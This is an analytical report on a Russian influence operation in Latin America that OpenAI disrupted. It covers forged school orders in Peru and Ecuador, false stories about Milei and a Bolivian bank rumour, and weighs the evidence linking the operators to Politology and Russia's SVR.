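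The forgers probably wanted the photographs more than the fifteen-minute lesson, which would do little for a Russian influence operation. Pictures of Peruvian teachers holding up Bandera's portrait, with reports on school letterhead crediting the Ukrainian embassy, would look like proof that Ukraine was promoting extremists to children. The forgers also encouraged schools to post the activity on their official social media accounts, where journalists could find it without dealing with the operators.

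The forgers had evidently studied genuine Peruvian orders. They cited the General Education Law, followed the official numbering style, added a file number and a verification code, and put staff initials under the director's name. A forger in Russia could have learned the format without help from SRC's employees, because UGEL 06 posts such notices on a public website.

The forgers were careless about other details. The file number belonged to an unrelated request from a member of the public to register for the electronic mailbox system. They also used the English word "grant" for the prize in an otherwise Spanish text. The word is also common in Russian, so it may be left over from a Russian draft, but Spanish speakers who deal with foreign donors use it too.

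### Whether the schools obeyed

The operators are the only known source for the claim that Peruvian schools complied and sent back photographs. Tupayachi's memorandum does not name any school that did so. Tupayachi told the local offices to make sure that schools held no such activity and sent no photographs, videos or reports, but a careful official would have given that instruction whether or not any school had already complied.

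Any replies went to the Gmail account, so only the forgers and Google could count them. Schools that followed the advice to publicise the activity would have left public traces. A dated post showing Bandera's portrait in a Lima classroom would be much better evidence than the internal report. OpenAI might have even better evidence if the operators uploaded any of the photographs to ChatGPT, but the press accounts do not mention this.

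The Ukrainian embassy does hold events at Peruvian schools, so investigators would need more than a picture of one to show that it was held because of the forgery. La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026), a news item of 26 June, describes a cultural activity that the embassy brought to the Romeo Luna Victoria school in San Borja, a district of Lima. This was five weeks after the date in the forged order, and nothing in the item connects the two. But it helps explain why a head teacher might have believed in an event organised with the embassy.

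### How the forgery came to light

Tupayachi signed the memorandum on Friday 17 July, eight weeks after the planned event, and UGEL 06 sent it to its schools the following Monday. The warning came from the education ministry, which the directorate is part of. The memorandum's references include a communication from the embassy, which supports BlackSeaNews's account that the embassy's enquiry came first. The embassy said it had not coordinated the activity or sent any documents about it.

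Tupayachi also listed what looked irregular in the order: the compulsory photographs and video, the unofficial email address and the unexplained money. Anyone who read the order closely in May could have noticed these, but checking the file number required access to the directorate's records.

The forgers may have avoided an early check by sending the order only to schools. They listed all seven local education offices as recipients and instructed them to supervise the activity. If those offices had received the order, someone would probably have called the directorate to ask about the new duty. Schools that ignored the order had less reason to report it, since head teachers receive a lot of official mail and the activity took only 15 minutes on one day.

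It is not clear how the embassy heard about the order. Its staff may have read the press stories that blamed Ukraine for the events, in which case the publicity the operators wanted also exposed the forgery.

Tupayachi asked local offices to collect evidence about who had made and spread the document, and raised the possibility of legal action. Neither UGEL 06 nor BlackSeaNews reports the result. The Gmail account would be an obvious place for Peruvian investigators to start, because Google may have kept the account's login records, though these would be less useful if whoever ran it used a VPN.

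The operators' account, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, matches the surviving order on the month, the impersonated directorate, the fake email address and the mention of Bandera. This match would be the strongest evidence if the operators wrote their account before the memorandum of 17 July, because anyone with a copy of the notice could have known these details after 20 July.

### Bandera and the quarrel between Poland and Ukraine

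Stepan Bandera (1909–1959) led a wing of the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists, which fought for an independent Ukraine and assassinated officials. Poland ruled what is now western Ukraine between the world wars. Coda Story, an online magazine, describes that rule as oppressive and says the Ukrainian far right still resents it. A Polish court convicted Bandera over the 1934 murder of Poland's interior minister. In 1941, Bandera's followers welcomed the German invasion of the Soviet Union and proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv. The Germans did not want such a state, so they arrested Bandera and held him for most of the rest of the war. A Soviet agent killed him in Munich in 1959.

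Poles remember him mainly because of the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), the organisation's paramilitary arm. RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimates that the UPA killed 100,000 Poles in the Volhynia massacres of 1943–45, which Poland recognises as genocide. RUSI wrongly calls Bandera the UPA's leader. He was in German custody when the massacres began, and others commanded the UPA. But many of its leaders came from his wing of the movement, and Poles still call its fighters Banderites.

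In Ukraine, some people honour the same fighters for resisting the Soviet Union, and Lviv has a statue of Bandera. According to RUSI, 22% of Ukrainians viewed him positively in 2012 and 74% did in 2022. Russia seized Crimea and then invaded the rest of Ukraine between those dates, so the change probably owes more to the war than to any new view of what happened in Volhynia. A Ukrainian can admire Bandera as an enemy of Moscow without thinking about Poland, but many Poles see tributes to him as praise for the people who murdered their relatives.

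Ukrainians have grievances too. *The only winner of the Poland-Ukraine scandal is Putin*, a June 2026 opinion piece in The Kyiv Independent, acknowledges that the UPA massacred tens of thousands of Polish civilians, but adds that Polish units retaliated brutally. It also describes Operation Vistula, in which communist Poland forced more than 140,000 Ukrainians and Lemkos, a related minority, from their homes.

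Lautman writes that Russia has spent decades using Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The forged order described a lesson that displayed Ukraine's current president beside Bandera as a fellow hero, which would have seemed to confirm that portrayal.

Petliura was a less obvious choice for a Polish audience. He led the short-lived Ukrainian republic after the First World War and allied himself with Poland against the Bolsheviks in 1920, so his portrait was unlikely to anger many Poles. But his soldiers killed many Jews in pogroms, and historians still disagree about how far he was responsible. The portrait would therefore have helped to link Ukraine with antisemitism.

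### The stories in the Peruvian and Polish press

OpenAI confirms that the Peruvian and Polish stories appeared, but the claim that the operators arranged them comes only from the operators themselves. According to Lautman, the stories accused Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. Huo cites the operators' own reports as the source for a response from a member of the European Parliament, but Bot Mutiny says that some of the articles OpenAI found included the response.

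Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman names the newspapers or the politician, or quotes the reaction. The reaction matters because a politician who condemned Ukraine over an event its embassy had not organised would have done what the operators wanted, while one who questioned the story would have made it harder to spread.

If some schools did hold the events, journalists would have had trouble spotting the deception. The photographs would have been genuine, and the teachers could have shown an official-looking order and honestly said they were following it. A reporter could have learned that Ukraine was not involved only by asking the embassy or the regional directorate.

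OpenAI wrote that the forgery "fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles". Those tensions were unusually high in the weeks after the forgery. Ukraine had given a military unit a title honouring the UPA, and Polish President Karol Nawrocki responded by stripping Zelensky of Poland's highest honour. The Kyiv Independent's *Fact check*, from June 2026, calls the dispute the most serious crisis between the two countries in years. It also reports that Matryoshka, a Russian-linked network of automated accounts, published fake posts on 22 June that blamed the dispute on widespread Nazism among Ukraine's elites.

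The Polish Institute of International Affairs concludes in *Escalating the Polish-Ukrainian dispute* (August 2026) that Russia did not engineer the crisis but benefits from it, because it wants to break up cooperation between Warsaw and Kyiv. RUSI similarly argues that Russian campaigns in Poland exploit historical grievances because open praise of Russia would fail there. A story about Peruvian children learning to admire Bandera would suit this approach, though the press accounts do not say when the Polish articles appeared or how many people read them.

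The Polish coverage also suggests that the operators' audience extended beyond Latin America. Few people in Latin America have heard of Bandera, but he is well known in Poland. Poland also matters more to the war, since much of the West's military aid to Ukraine passes through it. The operators may have chosen Bandera with Poland in mind, or they may have used him because Russian propagandists always do, and then found that Polish editors were interested.

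### The oath in Ecuador

Ecuadorian schools also received a forged order in the name of an education authority. BlackSeaNews reports that it told them to hold a ceremony to swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the American founder of the private military company Blackwater. Blackwater became notorious in 2007, when its guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad. A government is very unlikely to ask children to swear loyalty to Prince, but he did have a connection with Noboa.

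Noboa announced an alliance with Prince in March 2025, while running for re-election, according to Prensa Latina's *Candidate González rejects Blackwater’s arrival in Ecuador* (2025). Luisa González, the rival candidate, said the money should go to Ecuador's own police and armed forces and not to "mercenaries who don't know Ecuador". Two days later, Prensa Latina's *US mercenary questioned for campaigning in Ecuador* (2025) reported criticism of a video in which Prince urged people to vote for Noboa. Prensa Latina is the state news agency of Cuba, whose government is unfriendly to Noboa, but Ecuadorian officials also acknowledged the relationship. José de la Gasca, then Noboa's government minister, discussed Prince's advice on security in an interview with Primicias, an Ecuadorian news site.

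The forged order grotesquely exaggerated a relationship that many Ecuadorians already disliked. It would have made Noboa look like a dictator who treated a foreign mercenary as his equal. As BlackSeaNews describes it, the order had nothing to do with Ukraine, so it fits the operators' interest in domestic politics better than their campaign against Kyiv. OpenAI named Argentina and Bolivia as the main political targets, but this episode suggests that Noboa was one as well.

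BlackSeaNews says that some schools held the oath and that this caused a scandal in the regional press. Its account is third-hand, names no school or newspaper, and does not say whether the information about compliance came from journalists, officials or the operators. The government's reaction is better established. Gilda Alcívar, Ecuador's education minister, denounced the episode on 16 June 2026, which independently confirms that it had become a public matter but not that any school obeyed the order.

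Alcívar spoke out a month before the authorities in Lima issued their warning. Nobody there seems to have connected a political scandal in Ecuador with an odd message about Ukrainian culture at the time. In both cases, somebody posed as an education authority and asked schools for a ceremony that would embarrass the people it honoured. This similarity supports the view that the same people were behind both orders, but other forgers could have copied the idea. BlackSeaNews does not say whether the Ecuadorian order also asked for photographs.

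Exposure probably did more to repair the damage in Peru than in Ecuador. Once the embassy denied any involvement, nothing supported the accusation against Ukraine. In Ecuador, people who learned that the order was false could still conclude that some school heads had found it believable, and Noboa's opponents could use that against him.

### The claim about mercenaries for Ukraine

Another false story, spread on TikTok, claimed that Noboa's government was recruiting Ecuadorians to fight for Ukraine. The fact-checking outlet Lupa addressed the claim in *¿Teleamazonas acusó a Noboa de reclutar mercenarios para Ucrania?* ("Did Teleamazonas accuse Noboa of recruiting mercenaries for Ukraine?"). Judging by the title, the people spreading the story had apparently attributed it to Teleamazonas, an Ecuadorian television channel.

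Falsely using a broadcaster's name works much like falsely using an education authority's. Viewers who would ignore an anonymous accusation may believe it if they think professional journalists have checked it. They can look on the channel's website to see whether it ran the report, but few people do that for a short video on a phone.

Noboa's ties to Prince and other real events made the story of a secret recruitment scheme sound less far-fetched. In early 2024, Noboa's government planned to hand old Soviet-made weapons to the United States, which intended to pass them on to Ukraine, but Ecuador dropped the plan after Russia restricted imports of its bananas. Men from several Latin American countries, especially Colombia, have also gone to fight for Ukraine.

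The claim would have served both of the operators' apparent aims by presenting Ukraine as a country that uses poor foreigners as soldiers and Noboa as a president willing to supply them.

Lupa's fact-check is independent evidence that the claim was circulating, but showing that a broadcaster never aired a report does not identify who invented it. Only OpenAI's records, such as a draft of the script from before the video appeared, could connect the video to the operators.

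### The Brazilian influencer

The evidence is weakest for Brazil. BlackSeaNews mentions a fabricated story about a Brazilian influencer being sold to Ukraine. The wording is garbled, but it seems to mean that the operators took credit for the story in their internal reports. BlackSeaNews does not name the influencer, say where the story appeared or mention any response from Brazilian officials.

Calling the story fabricated means that it was untrue, but does not establish who made it up. The operators may have written it, spread someone else's story, or only read about it and added it to their list of achievements. The last possibility is serious because they reportedly asked ChatGPT for incidents they could claim.

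A story about a person being sold to Ukraine fits their other work because it would portray the country as criminal, much as the recruitment claim portrayed it as a buyer of foreign soldiers. But many people produce false stories about Ukraine, so the similar theme is poor evidence of who made this one.

Lautman does not name Brazil among the operation's targets, though it may be one of the unnamed "other Latin American countries". Because Brazilians speak Portuguese, the operators would have needed different translations and press contacts there. If they only took credit for someone else's story, they may not have been active in Brazil.

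## Fabrications aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia

OpenAI named Argentina and Bolivia as the main countries whose politics the operators tried to influence, but the press accounts of its report describe only three examples: a story about Argentine President Milei's dogs, graffiti in Buenos Aires, and a rumour about Bolivian banks. The operators claimed credit for all three in their internal reports. As with the Brazilian influencer, no published evidence from outside those reports shows that they were responsible.

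### Argentina under Milei

Javier Milei, a libertarian economist, became president of Argentina in December 2023 after a campaign in which he waved a chainsaw to symbolise his planned cuts to public spending. Annual inflation fell from 211% in 2023 to just over 31% in 2025, and his party won the midterm elections in October 2025. But pensioners, students and university staff protested against the cuts. Milei had promised that the "caste", his word for the political elite, would pay for the recovery, but his critics said that ordinary people were paying instead.

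Milei also changed Argentina's position on Russia. His predecessor, Alberto Fernández, visited Moscow three weeks before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and offered Argentina as Russia's gateway to Latin America. Milei invited President Zelensky to his inauguration, turned down an invitation to join the BRICS group of countries, which includes Russia, and in 2024 brought Argentina into the group that coordinates military aid to Ukraine. His support for Ukraine weakened after Washington changed its policy. In February 2025, Argentina abstained in the UN General Assembly vote on a Ukrainian resolution calling for Russia to withdraw.

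### The Cartier collars

The false story that Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs was likely to seem plausible, because Argentines know a lot about the dogs and how he treats them. They are mastiffs, most of them cloned from an earlier pet and named after free-market economists. Milei calls them his children and had their faces engraved on his ceremonial baton. The story also made him look like a member of the political "caste" he campaigned against, since it showed him buying jewellery for his pets while cutting pensions.

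The story is also hard to disprove. Milei could deny buying the collars, but because the purchase never happened, he had no records of it to produce, and a jeweller may refuse to discuss its customers. A fact-checker would have to trace the story to its first appearance and show that nothing supported it.

Lautman calls the story fabricated but does not say when or where it first appeared, which outlets repeated it, or who debunked it. It must have appeared before October 2026, because by then others had linked it to Politology, the network OpenAI thinks may be connected to Dark Clark. Nothing published shows whether the operators invented the story or only took credit for it.

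A similar story had already circulated about Ukraine in 2023, when a network that researchers later tied to Russia spread a claim that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million at Cartier in New York. The supposed receipt was dated on a day she spent in Canada. Cartier is an obvious choice for anyone inventing a story about extravagance, so the shared brand is very weak evidence of who wrote the Argentine version. But both stories use the same method. They accuse a leader of living in luxury while asking for sacrifices, which can annoy even readers with no interest in foreign policy.

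Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told Huo that Russians constantly attempt "narrative laundering", passing a false story from one outlet to another until readers lose track of where it came from. Odessa Journal, a Ukrainian news site, describes an example from an earlier Russian campaign in Argentina. Editors admitted publishing material without properly checking who wrote it, because they trusted intermediaries who claimed to represent "business groups". Such editors may not know that the client is Russian. The collar story could have reached the press this way, though neither Lautman nor Odessa Journal says that it did.

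Odessa Journal also raises the possibility that someone inside the Russian network embezzled money meant for journalists. If so, the people running that campaign had a financial reason to exaggerate their press coverage, as well as the usual wish to please a superior. Nobody has reported embezzlement in Dark Clark, but its operators also reported press coverage to someone who may not have been able to check it easily.

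### Graffiti in Buenos Aires

Anti-Milei graffiti did appear in Buenos Aires, and the operators claimed responsibility for it. Lautman does not quote the slogans or say when or where in the city they appeared. Others had also linked this graffiti to Politology.

An operator in Moscow could easily claim credit for graffiti in Buenos Aires by finding a photograph online and sending it to a superior as proof of success. The city has plenty of political graffiti, and thousands of Argentines dislike Milei enough to write on a wall without being paid. More convincing evidence would be a message ordering a particular slogan before it appeared, or a payment to the person who painted it.

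If the operators did commission the graffiti, they needed someone in the city to paint it. That person might have known no more about the client than SRC's employees knew about Mia Clark. The graffiti would have cost little, and photographs of it could have reached people who never walked past the wall and made one paid slogan look like a popular movement.

Fact-checkers can do little about graffiti, because a slogan that insults the president expresses an opinion. The deception is in hiding who paid for it. Exposing the payment can hurt genuine critics who had nothing to do with it, because a government can then dismiss them as Russian agents.

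According to Odessa Journal, the earlier Russian campaign secretly commissioned anti-Ukrainian graffiti in Buenos Aires and hung protest banners at football matches. The operators claimed responsibility for graffiti that Lautman describes as anti-Milei. The two accounts may refer to the same graffiti, since a slogan attacking Milei for helping Ukraine would fit both. The wording would show whether the graffiti belonged to a campaign about the war or about Argentina's own politics.

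### The saboteurs in Chile

Odessa Journal gives another example from the earlier campaign, a fabricated story that Chile had arrested "Argentine saboteurs" whom Milei had sent to attack a gas pipeline. Neither Lautman nor BlackSeaNews lists it among the operators' claims, so it should not count as a Dark Clark fabrication. But it shows that Russians working in Argentina were willing to go well beyond mocking the president.

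Gas has caused tension between Argentina and Chile before. Argentina began cutting its exports to Chile in 2004 during a shortage at home, and Chileans had to find more expensive fuel. The two countries also nearly went to war in 1978 over islands in the far south. A reader who remembered either episode might find the sabotage story less absurd than a foreigner would. Odessa Journal says the aim was to create international tension, which the collar story could hardly have done.

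However, the sabotage story was easier to debunk. An arrest involves police, a court and probably a protest from the Argentine embassy, so a reporter could check it with a few phone calls. The collar story accused Milei of something much less serious, but it gave fact-checkers fewer places to look.

### Bolivia's change of government

The left-wing Movement for Socialism governed Bolivia for all but one of the 20 years before November 2025, most recently under Luis Arce. By the end of Arce's term, the country was short of dollars and fuel, prices were rising fast, and Arce and former president Evo Morales were fighting for control of the party. Rodrigo Paz, a centre-right senator, won the presidential run-off in October and took office in November. When he cut fuel subsidies in December, trade unions organised protests and blockades.

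Arce's government was friendly to Moscow. It abstained on UN resolutions condemning the invasion of Ukraine and signed a lithium contract with a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Rosatom was also building a nuclear research centre near La Paz. Paz promised to restore relations with the United States and review the lithium contract. Ukraine was never as prominent in Bolivian politics as in Milei's foreign policy, and a story about Zelensky would probably have interested few Bolivian voters.

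### The rumour about cash withdrawals

BlackSeaNews reports that the operators claimed credit for rumours that Bolivian banks were limiting cash withdrawals, and it groups these rumours with the operators' "fabricated" stories. It does not say when the rumours spread, whether they named a particular bank, or how many people heard them, and it mentions no denial by the banking regulator or check by the fact-checking organisation Bolivia Verifica. Its account is third-hand, so even the operators' claim of credit is less certain than their claims about Argentina.

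A rumour like this could easily have started without Russian help. Bolivian banks had restricted how many dollars customers could withdraw or spend abroad. In April 2023, the regulator took over Banco Fassil, one of the country's largest banks, after customers queued for weeks to get their money out. Older Bolivians could also remember 1982, when the government converted dollar deposits into local currency and savers lost much of their money. Someone could have started the rumour by mistaking a notice about dollars for one about all cash.

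These experiences would also have helped anyone who wanted to spread the rumour deliberately. The operators would have needed only a few messages in WhatsApp groups, not a forged document. That makes their claim hard to verify, because private messages leave little for an outside investigator to find.

Antoniuk does not link any of the operators' fake documents or audio scripts to Bolivia or Argentina, or say which countries the fact-checks and official denials that OpenAI found came from. The known cases in Peru and Ecuador could account for all of those responses, so OpenAI's finding is not evidence that anyone investigated the collars or the bank rumour.

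### Why a false banking rumour is dangerous

A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits and keeps only part in cash. This works as long as customers do not all want their money at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect others to withdraw. It is then sensible for each depositor to withdraw too, because those who reach the counter last may get nothing.

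People can therefore join a run without believing the rumour that started it. Suppose a customer thinks there is only a 5% chance that the bank will limit withdrawals. Many people would still go to a cash machine, because the trip takes half an hour and being unable to reach a month's wages could mean missing the rent. Another customer may be certain the rumour is false but worry that the first customer will empty the machine, which is also a good reason to go.

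The rumour can then begin to come true. Banks stock cash machines for a normal day's withdrawals, so a modest increase can empty some of them by the afternoon. Photographs of empty machines or queues look like confirmation. A branch manager may also cap withdrawals to make the cash last until the next delivery, which imposes the limit the bank denied planning.

Official denials are less effective against a false story about withdrawal limits than against most false stories, because a government that really planned such limits would also deny it until the last moment to avoid a bank run. In December 2001, Argentina limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week, a measure known as the *corralito* ("little pen"). Riots followed, and the president resigned within three weeks. People elsewhere in the region still use the word when they worry about their savings.

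Bulgaria had a bank run of this kind in June 2014. Depositors withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) from First Investment Bank in a single day after emails and text messages claimed that banks were in trouble. Another bank had collapsed a week earlier, which made the messages believable, and First Investment Bank needed emergency support from the state. Banco Fassil's failure could have made the rumour the operators claimed believable in Bolivia, though nobody has reported that the rumour led to a run.

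A rumour can also do damage when it falls well short of causing a bank run. Frightened savers may buy dollars on the street, which pushes up the price of the dollar. During 2025, a dollar on Bolivia's parallel market at times cost more than twice the official rate. A rumour that sent even a small share of savings into that market would have made imported goods more expensive for people who had never heard it.

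### Hostility to Ukraine and interference at home

To turn Peruvians or Ecuadorians against Ukraine, the operators first had to give them a reason to care about a distant country, so their stories brought Ukraine into local schools or accused it of taking local men as soldiers. The stories aimed at domestic politics were about dogs, wages and bank accounts, which readers already cared about. Domestic stories also give readers less reason to suspect Russia, because nothing in them concerns Russian interests.

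In Argentina, Milei was an ally of Kyiv, so any story that made him less popular, even one about dog collars, might also weaken support for Ukraine. The Bolivian rumour could make people distrust their banks and government, but it would not change what anyone thought of the war.

The evidence for the anti-Ukrainian work is also stronger, partly because the forged Peruvian order survives. For Argentina and Bolivia, the published record consists mainly of the operators' claims and, in the Argentine cases, the earlier links to Politology. The operators may have done much more there than three examples suggest, or less than their superior believed.

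### A political side or opportunism

Even if the operators had nothing to do with the graffiti, their claim of credit would suggest that somebody in Russia wanted to see Milei attacked. An operator who wants to impress a superior will claim only events that the superior would welcome.

On that basis, the operators seem to have opposed governments close to Washington. Milei is one of President Trump's firmest allies in the region, and Daniel Noboa, who was embarrassed by the forged oath in Ecuador, has also sought American help. Both presidents are on the right, but none of the press accounts describes the operators promoting a left-wing party or candidate, and the attacks would have suited any of the presidents' opponents.

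The Bolivian rumour may or may not fit this pattern, depending on when it spread. Before November 2025, it would have hurt Arce, and Layan and colleagues report that a Russian team went to La Paz in 2024 to help him. After November 2025, it would have hurt Paz. The later date seems more likely, because the only act in the internal reports with a known date took place in May 2026 and a superior in Russia had little reason to welcome trouble for Arce. Neither reason is strong, since OpenAI may have seen reports covering several years, and Layan and colleagues were writing about Politology, which may not have run Dark Clark.

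The operators were more clearly opportunistic in their choice of subjects than of targets. They used whatever people in each country already worried or joked about, which is compatible with having a fixed target. A false story about a friend of Moscow, such as the government of Cuba or Nicaragua, would be good evidence that they simply attacked whoever was vulnerable, but no such story is known.

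### Reactions in Buenos Aires and La Paz

Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny, Huo and Lautman mention no response from the Argentine or Bolivian government in their coverage of OpenAI's report. They were writing for readers outside the region, within two days of the report's publication, and could have missed a statement in the local press. BlackSeaNews, writing a month later, also mentions no response.

Silence from Argentina would be slightly surprising, because its government had announced in 2025 that it had uncovered La Compañía's work, and OpenAI's findings could have helped support that announcement. Officials may have thought the new report added little, or preferred not to remind voters of the collars. OpenAI shared information with authorities it did not name, so either government could also have received details privately.

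Bolivian officials had a better reason to keep quiet, because denouncing the bank rumour would have meant repeating it, and some savers might have first heard it from the government.

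## Who was behind the operation

Accounts of Dark Clark say that its operators were in Russia, that they belonged to Politology, and that the SVR directed them. OpenAI vouched only for the claim that they were in Russia. It reported signs of a link to Politology but did not say that the operators belonged to it. The case for the SVR's involvement comes from journalists who investigated Politology months before OpenAI published its report.

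### Operators in Russia

In passages that Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny quote, OpenAI called Dark Clark "a Russian operation" and the people behind it "a Russian group", without qualifying either phrase. It also attributed the operators' use of VPNs to their location.

The operators were very probably in Russia. Russian speakers abroad could have done the same work, and Politology has had staff in Africa and Latin America, but someone in La Paz or Madrid would not have needed a VPN to use ChatGPT. Another government could in theory have posed as Russians, but it would have had to write reports about wages and hiring on the off chance that OpenAI would read them.

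They could have worked for a state agency, a political consultancy or a private contractor, and their location does not show which. In the Iranian case, OpenAI could not name the organisation but did describe its type, saying the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor". The press accounts report no such description of Dark Clark, only the possible link to Politology, and they paraphrase OpenAI on that link instead of quoting it. Antoniuk writes that the evidence "suggested connections", and Lautman writes that OpenAI "could not determine whether the same organization was behind both operations". BlackSeaNews left out this uncertainty and named Politology as the organiser.

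### Prigozhin's political consultants

Yevgeny Prigozhin founded Wagner and financed the "troll factory" that targeted American voters in 2016. Politology, which its staff call "the Company" ("La Compañía" in Spanish), did political work for him abroad. The research group All Eyes on Wagner (2026) calls it Africa Politology and describes it as Wagner's influence arm. The United States sanctioned Politology in January 2023 for acting on Prigozhin's behalf.

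Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after he led a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. Many of his people stayed, and *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) found that at least 17 of the 60 agents had worked for him. Sergei Mashkevich, who runs Politology's projects worldwide, and Sergei Klyukin, who heads its analysis department, had both joined in 2018 and worked in Sudan, where Politology tried to keep President Omar al-Bashir in power. Exactly a year after Prigozhin's death, someone at Politology ordered 245 carnations, a flower of mourning in Russia.

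Politology developed its methods in the Central African Republic, where Wagner's fighters also operated. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes how Politology recruited a local journalist, Ephrem Yalike. He earned $50 an article, and three articles brought in more than his usual monthly salary. He fled the country after his Russian employers suspected him of being a mole and threatened his life.

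By 2024, Politology was active in about 30 countries. In August of that year, it recorded placing 516 articles for $340,000. It bought fake Facebook accounts and copied the website of an American- and European-backed railway project in Angola, using the same address with one "r" missing. In Namibia, its staff forged a letter in which Britain offered to finance the opposition in exchange for oil benefits. They estimated that the story reached 1.7 million people on social media, and it drew an official denial.

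The Namibian letter resembles the forged school orders in Peru and Ecuador because in each case the forger used a government's name to embarrass that government or its friends. But many groups could have forged documents in Latin America without Politology's help.

### The leaked documents

Most of what outsiders know about Politology's recent work comes from 76 internal documents, totaling 1,431 pages in Russian, that an anonymous source leaked to the editor-in-chief of The Continent, a pan-African newspaper. They include strategy papers, staff biographies, budgets, expense claims and reports on campaigns. The Continent shared them with Forbidden Stories, All Eyes on Wagner, openDemocracy and the Russian investigative outlets IStories and Dossier Center, among others. The partners began publishing in February 2026.

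They compared the documents with public information and earlier investigations, consulted European security sources, and concluded that the documents were authentic. Some details fit information from outside the leak. For example, the man who handled Politology's logistics had rented offices at a St Petersburg address that American officials already associated with the network.

The leaked documents can be genuine and still contain false claims. Peruchon and Layan warn that Politology's staff praised their own exploits, took credit for other organisations' achievements and left out their own failures. OpenAI found the same pattern in Dark Clark's internal reports. The budgets, plane tickets and orders in the leak are therefore better evidence than the reports on results.

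The partners also worked from the same files, so their agreement does little to confirm what the files contain. The latest document in the original leak dates from 6 November 2024, 18 months before the forged order in Lima. Forbidden Stories later saw documents showing that at least 52 people were working at the St Petersburg headquarters in December 2025. These show that Politology survived, but give little information about what it was doing in Latin America by then.

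### The SVR takeover

The leaked files mention the SVR repeatedly. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) concluded from the context that the abbreviation meant the Foreign Intelligence Service. In a strategy paper apparently written in August 2023, Politology asked the SVR to get a Russian agent into the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic and to provide information about French and American military plans in the Sahel. These requests show that the two organisations cooperated, but not that one controlled the other.

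The evidence of SVR control comes from a document prepared for a meeting between the SVR and Mashkevich on 15 December that year. Forbidden Stories saw the document, which was not part of the original leak. In it, a person affiliated with the SVR asks which bank Politology will use and how it will spend the money without attracting Russian regulators' attention. Politology replies that it needs "a contact from the Service" to help open an account.

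Five days after the meeting, the Russian companies Intertechtrade and Inter signed a contract. Layan and colleagues infer that the SVR was to pay Intertechtrade, which would pass the money to Inter in amounts small enough to avoid notice. They also think Intertechtrade's director was probably invented, because the official databases contained only a passport and a phone number for him. Dark Clark's operators also invented a director, but shell companies often have false directors, so this does not connect them to Intertechtrade.

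Layan and colleagues name two SVR officers who they say deal with Politology: Dmitry Faddeev, a general who sets its main strategic priorities, and Ilya Savelyev, who keeps in regular contact with its managers. Savelyev was Russia's consul in Mumbai in 2015 and now directs a research centre on Africa and the BRICS countries, which include India. No published evidence links this background to SRC's studies of Indian communities abroad, and many Russian officials have served in India.

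The payment route is the least certain part of the account. Peruchon and Layan wrote that a financial link with the SVR was hard to establish because Politology handled part of its budget in cash, and the December contract shows such a link only if the inference about the SVR's payments is right. But European security sources also told the consortium that the SVR had moved from supporting Politology to supervising it by the end of 2023. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) dates the takeover to December 2023 in its May investigation of the Central African Republic. Together, the planning document, the contract and the sources make a good case for a takeover, though outsiders cannot question the unnamed sources.

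### Politology in Argentina

According to Forbidden Stories, Politology's aims in Argentina in 2024 were to discourage military support for Ukraine, damage Milei's reputation, and create tension with Chile. The first two are similar to the aims OpenAI inferred for Dark Clark.

Politology pursued these aims mostly by paying for articles. The Rio Times' *Leaked Documents Expose Russia’s Propaganda Network Across Latin America* puts the cost at roughly $280,000 for about 250 articles in more than 20 outlets, or around $1,100 each. Peruchon and Layan found that some fees in Argentina reached $2,500. The budget was among the largest digital propaganda budgets the consortium found in the 15 or more countries it reviewed.

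These figures come from Politology's own accounts, and Forbidden Stories cautions that they may be inflated. An intermediary could also have charged for an article that a newspaper would have run anyway.

The Buenos Aires graffiti that the Dark Clark operators claimed would have been consistent with Politology's other activities. Politology took credit for a protest banner at an Argentine football match in August 2024, and in Angola it spent $3,400 on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by President Joe Biden.

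Forbidden Stories reports that the network had left Argentina by November 2025.

### The mission to Bolivia

Politology worked against the Argentine government but for the Bolivian one. In June 2024, army officers attempted a coup against President Luis Arce, whose rivals accused him of staging it to win sympathy. The seven Politology specialists who flew to La Paz that July were supposed to help him regain control of the story and improve his chances of re-election.

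*Inside the Propaganda Unit Sent by Russia to Help the Bolivian President* (Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes plans to write speeches for Arce and senior officials, hold focus groups in seven cities and attack former president Evo Morales. The specialists also planned to blame the coup attempt on foreigners. Milei was one of those they considered blaming, so Politology's work in Bolivia also served its campaign against him.

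They claimed a good deal of influence, writing that they had recommended a "purge" of the government on 23 July and that Arce had decided to make changes on 1 August. The consortium could not verify that their advice caused the reshuffle, and Bolivian civil society groups had also called for one. Their reported purchase of 40 phones, 20 computers and 80 SIM cards for a new office is easier to believe because it is an expense rather than an achievement.

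The mission failed. Arce announced in May 2025 that he would not run again, and in December police arrested him on corruption charges. Politology had moved its seven specialists elsewhere by the end of the year.

Politology was interested in Bolivia, so it is a plausible source of later propaganda against Paz, including the rumour about cash withdrawals. But by May 2026, the month of the Lima forgery, it had reportedly closed its operations in both countries that OpenAI singled out. Its staff could have continued the work from St Petersburg, where they would have needed VPNs to use ChatGPT, or somebody else could have taken it over.

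### Argentina's announcement about La Compañía

Argentina's government had publicly accused the network before the leak appeared. On 18 June 2025, Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni, announced that the intelligence service had identified a group of Russian residents working for "La Compañía". Adorni linked it to the Russian government and to Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's online influence campaign. He said its tasks included producing social media content, influencing local foundations and other civil society groups, running focus groups and collecting political information.

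Several of these tasks also appear in the leaked files. Adorni had no known access to those files, so his announcement gives the journalists' account some independent support. It offers much less evidence about Dark Clark, because he made it 16 months before OpenAI's report and did not mention SRC. The man the government accused of leading the group denied the allegations, according to Forbidden Stories.

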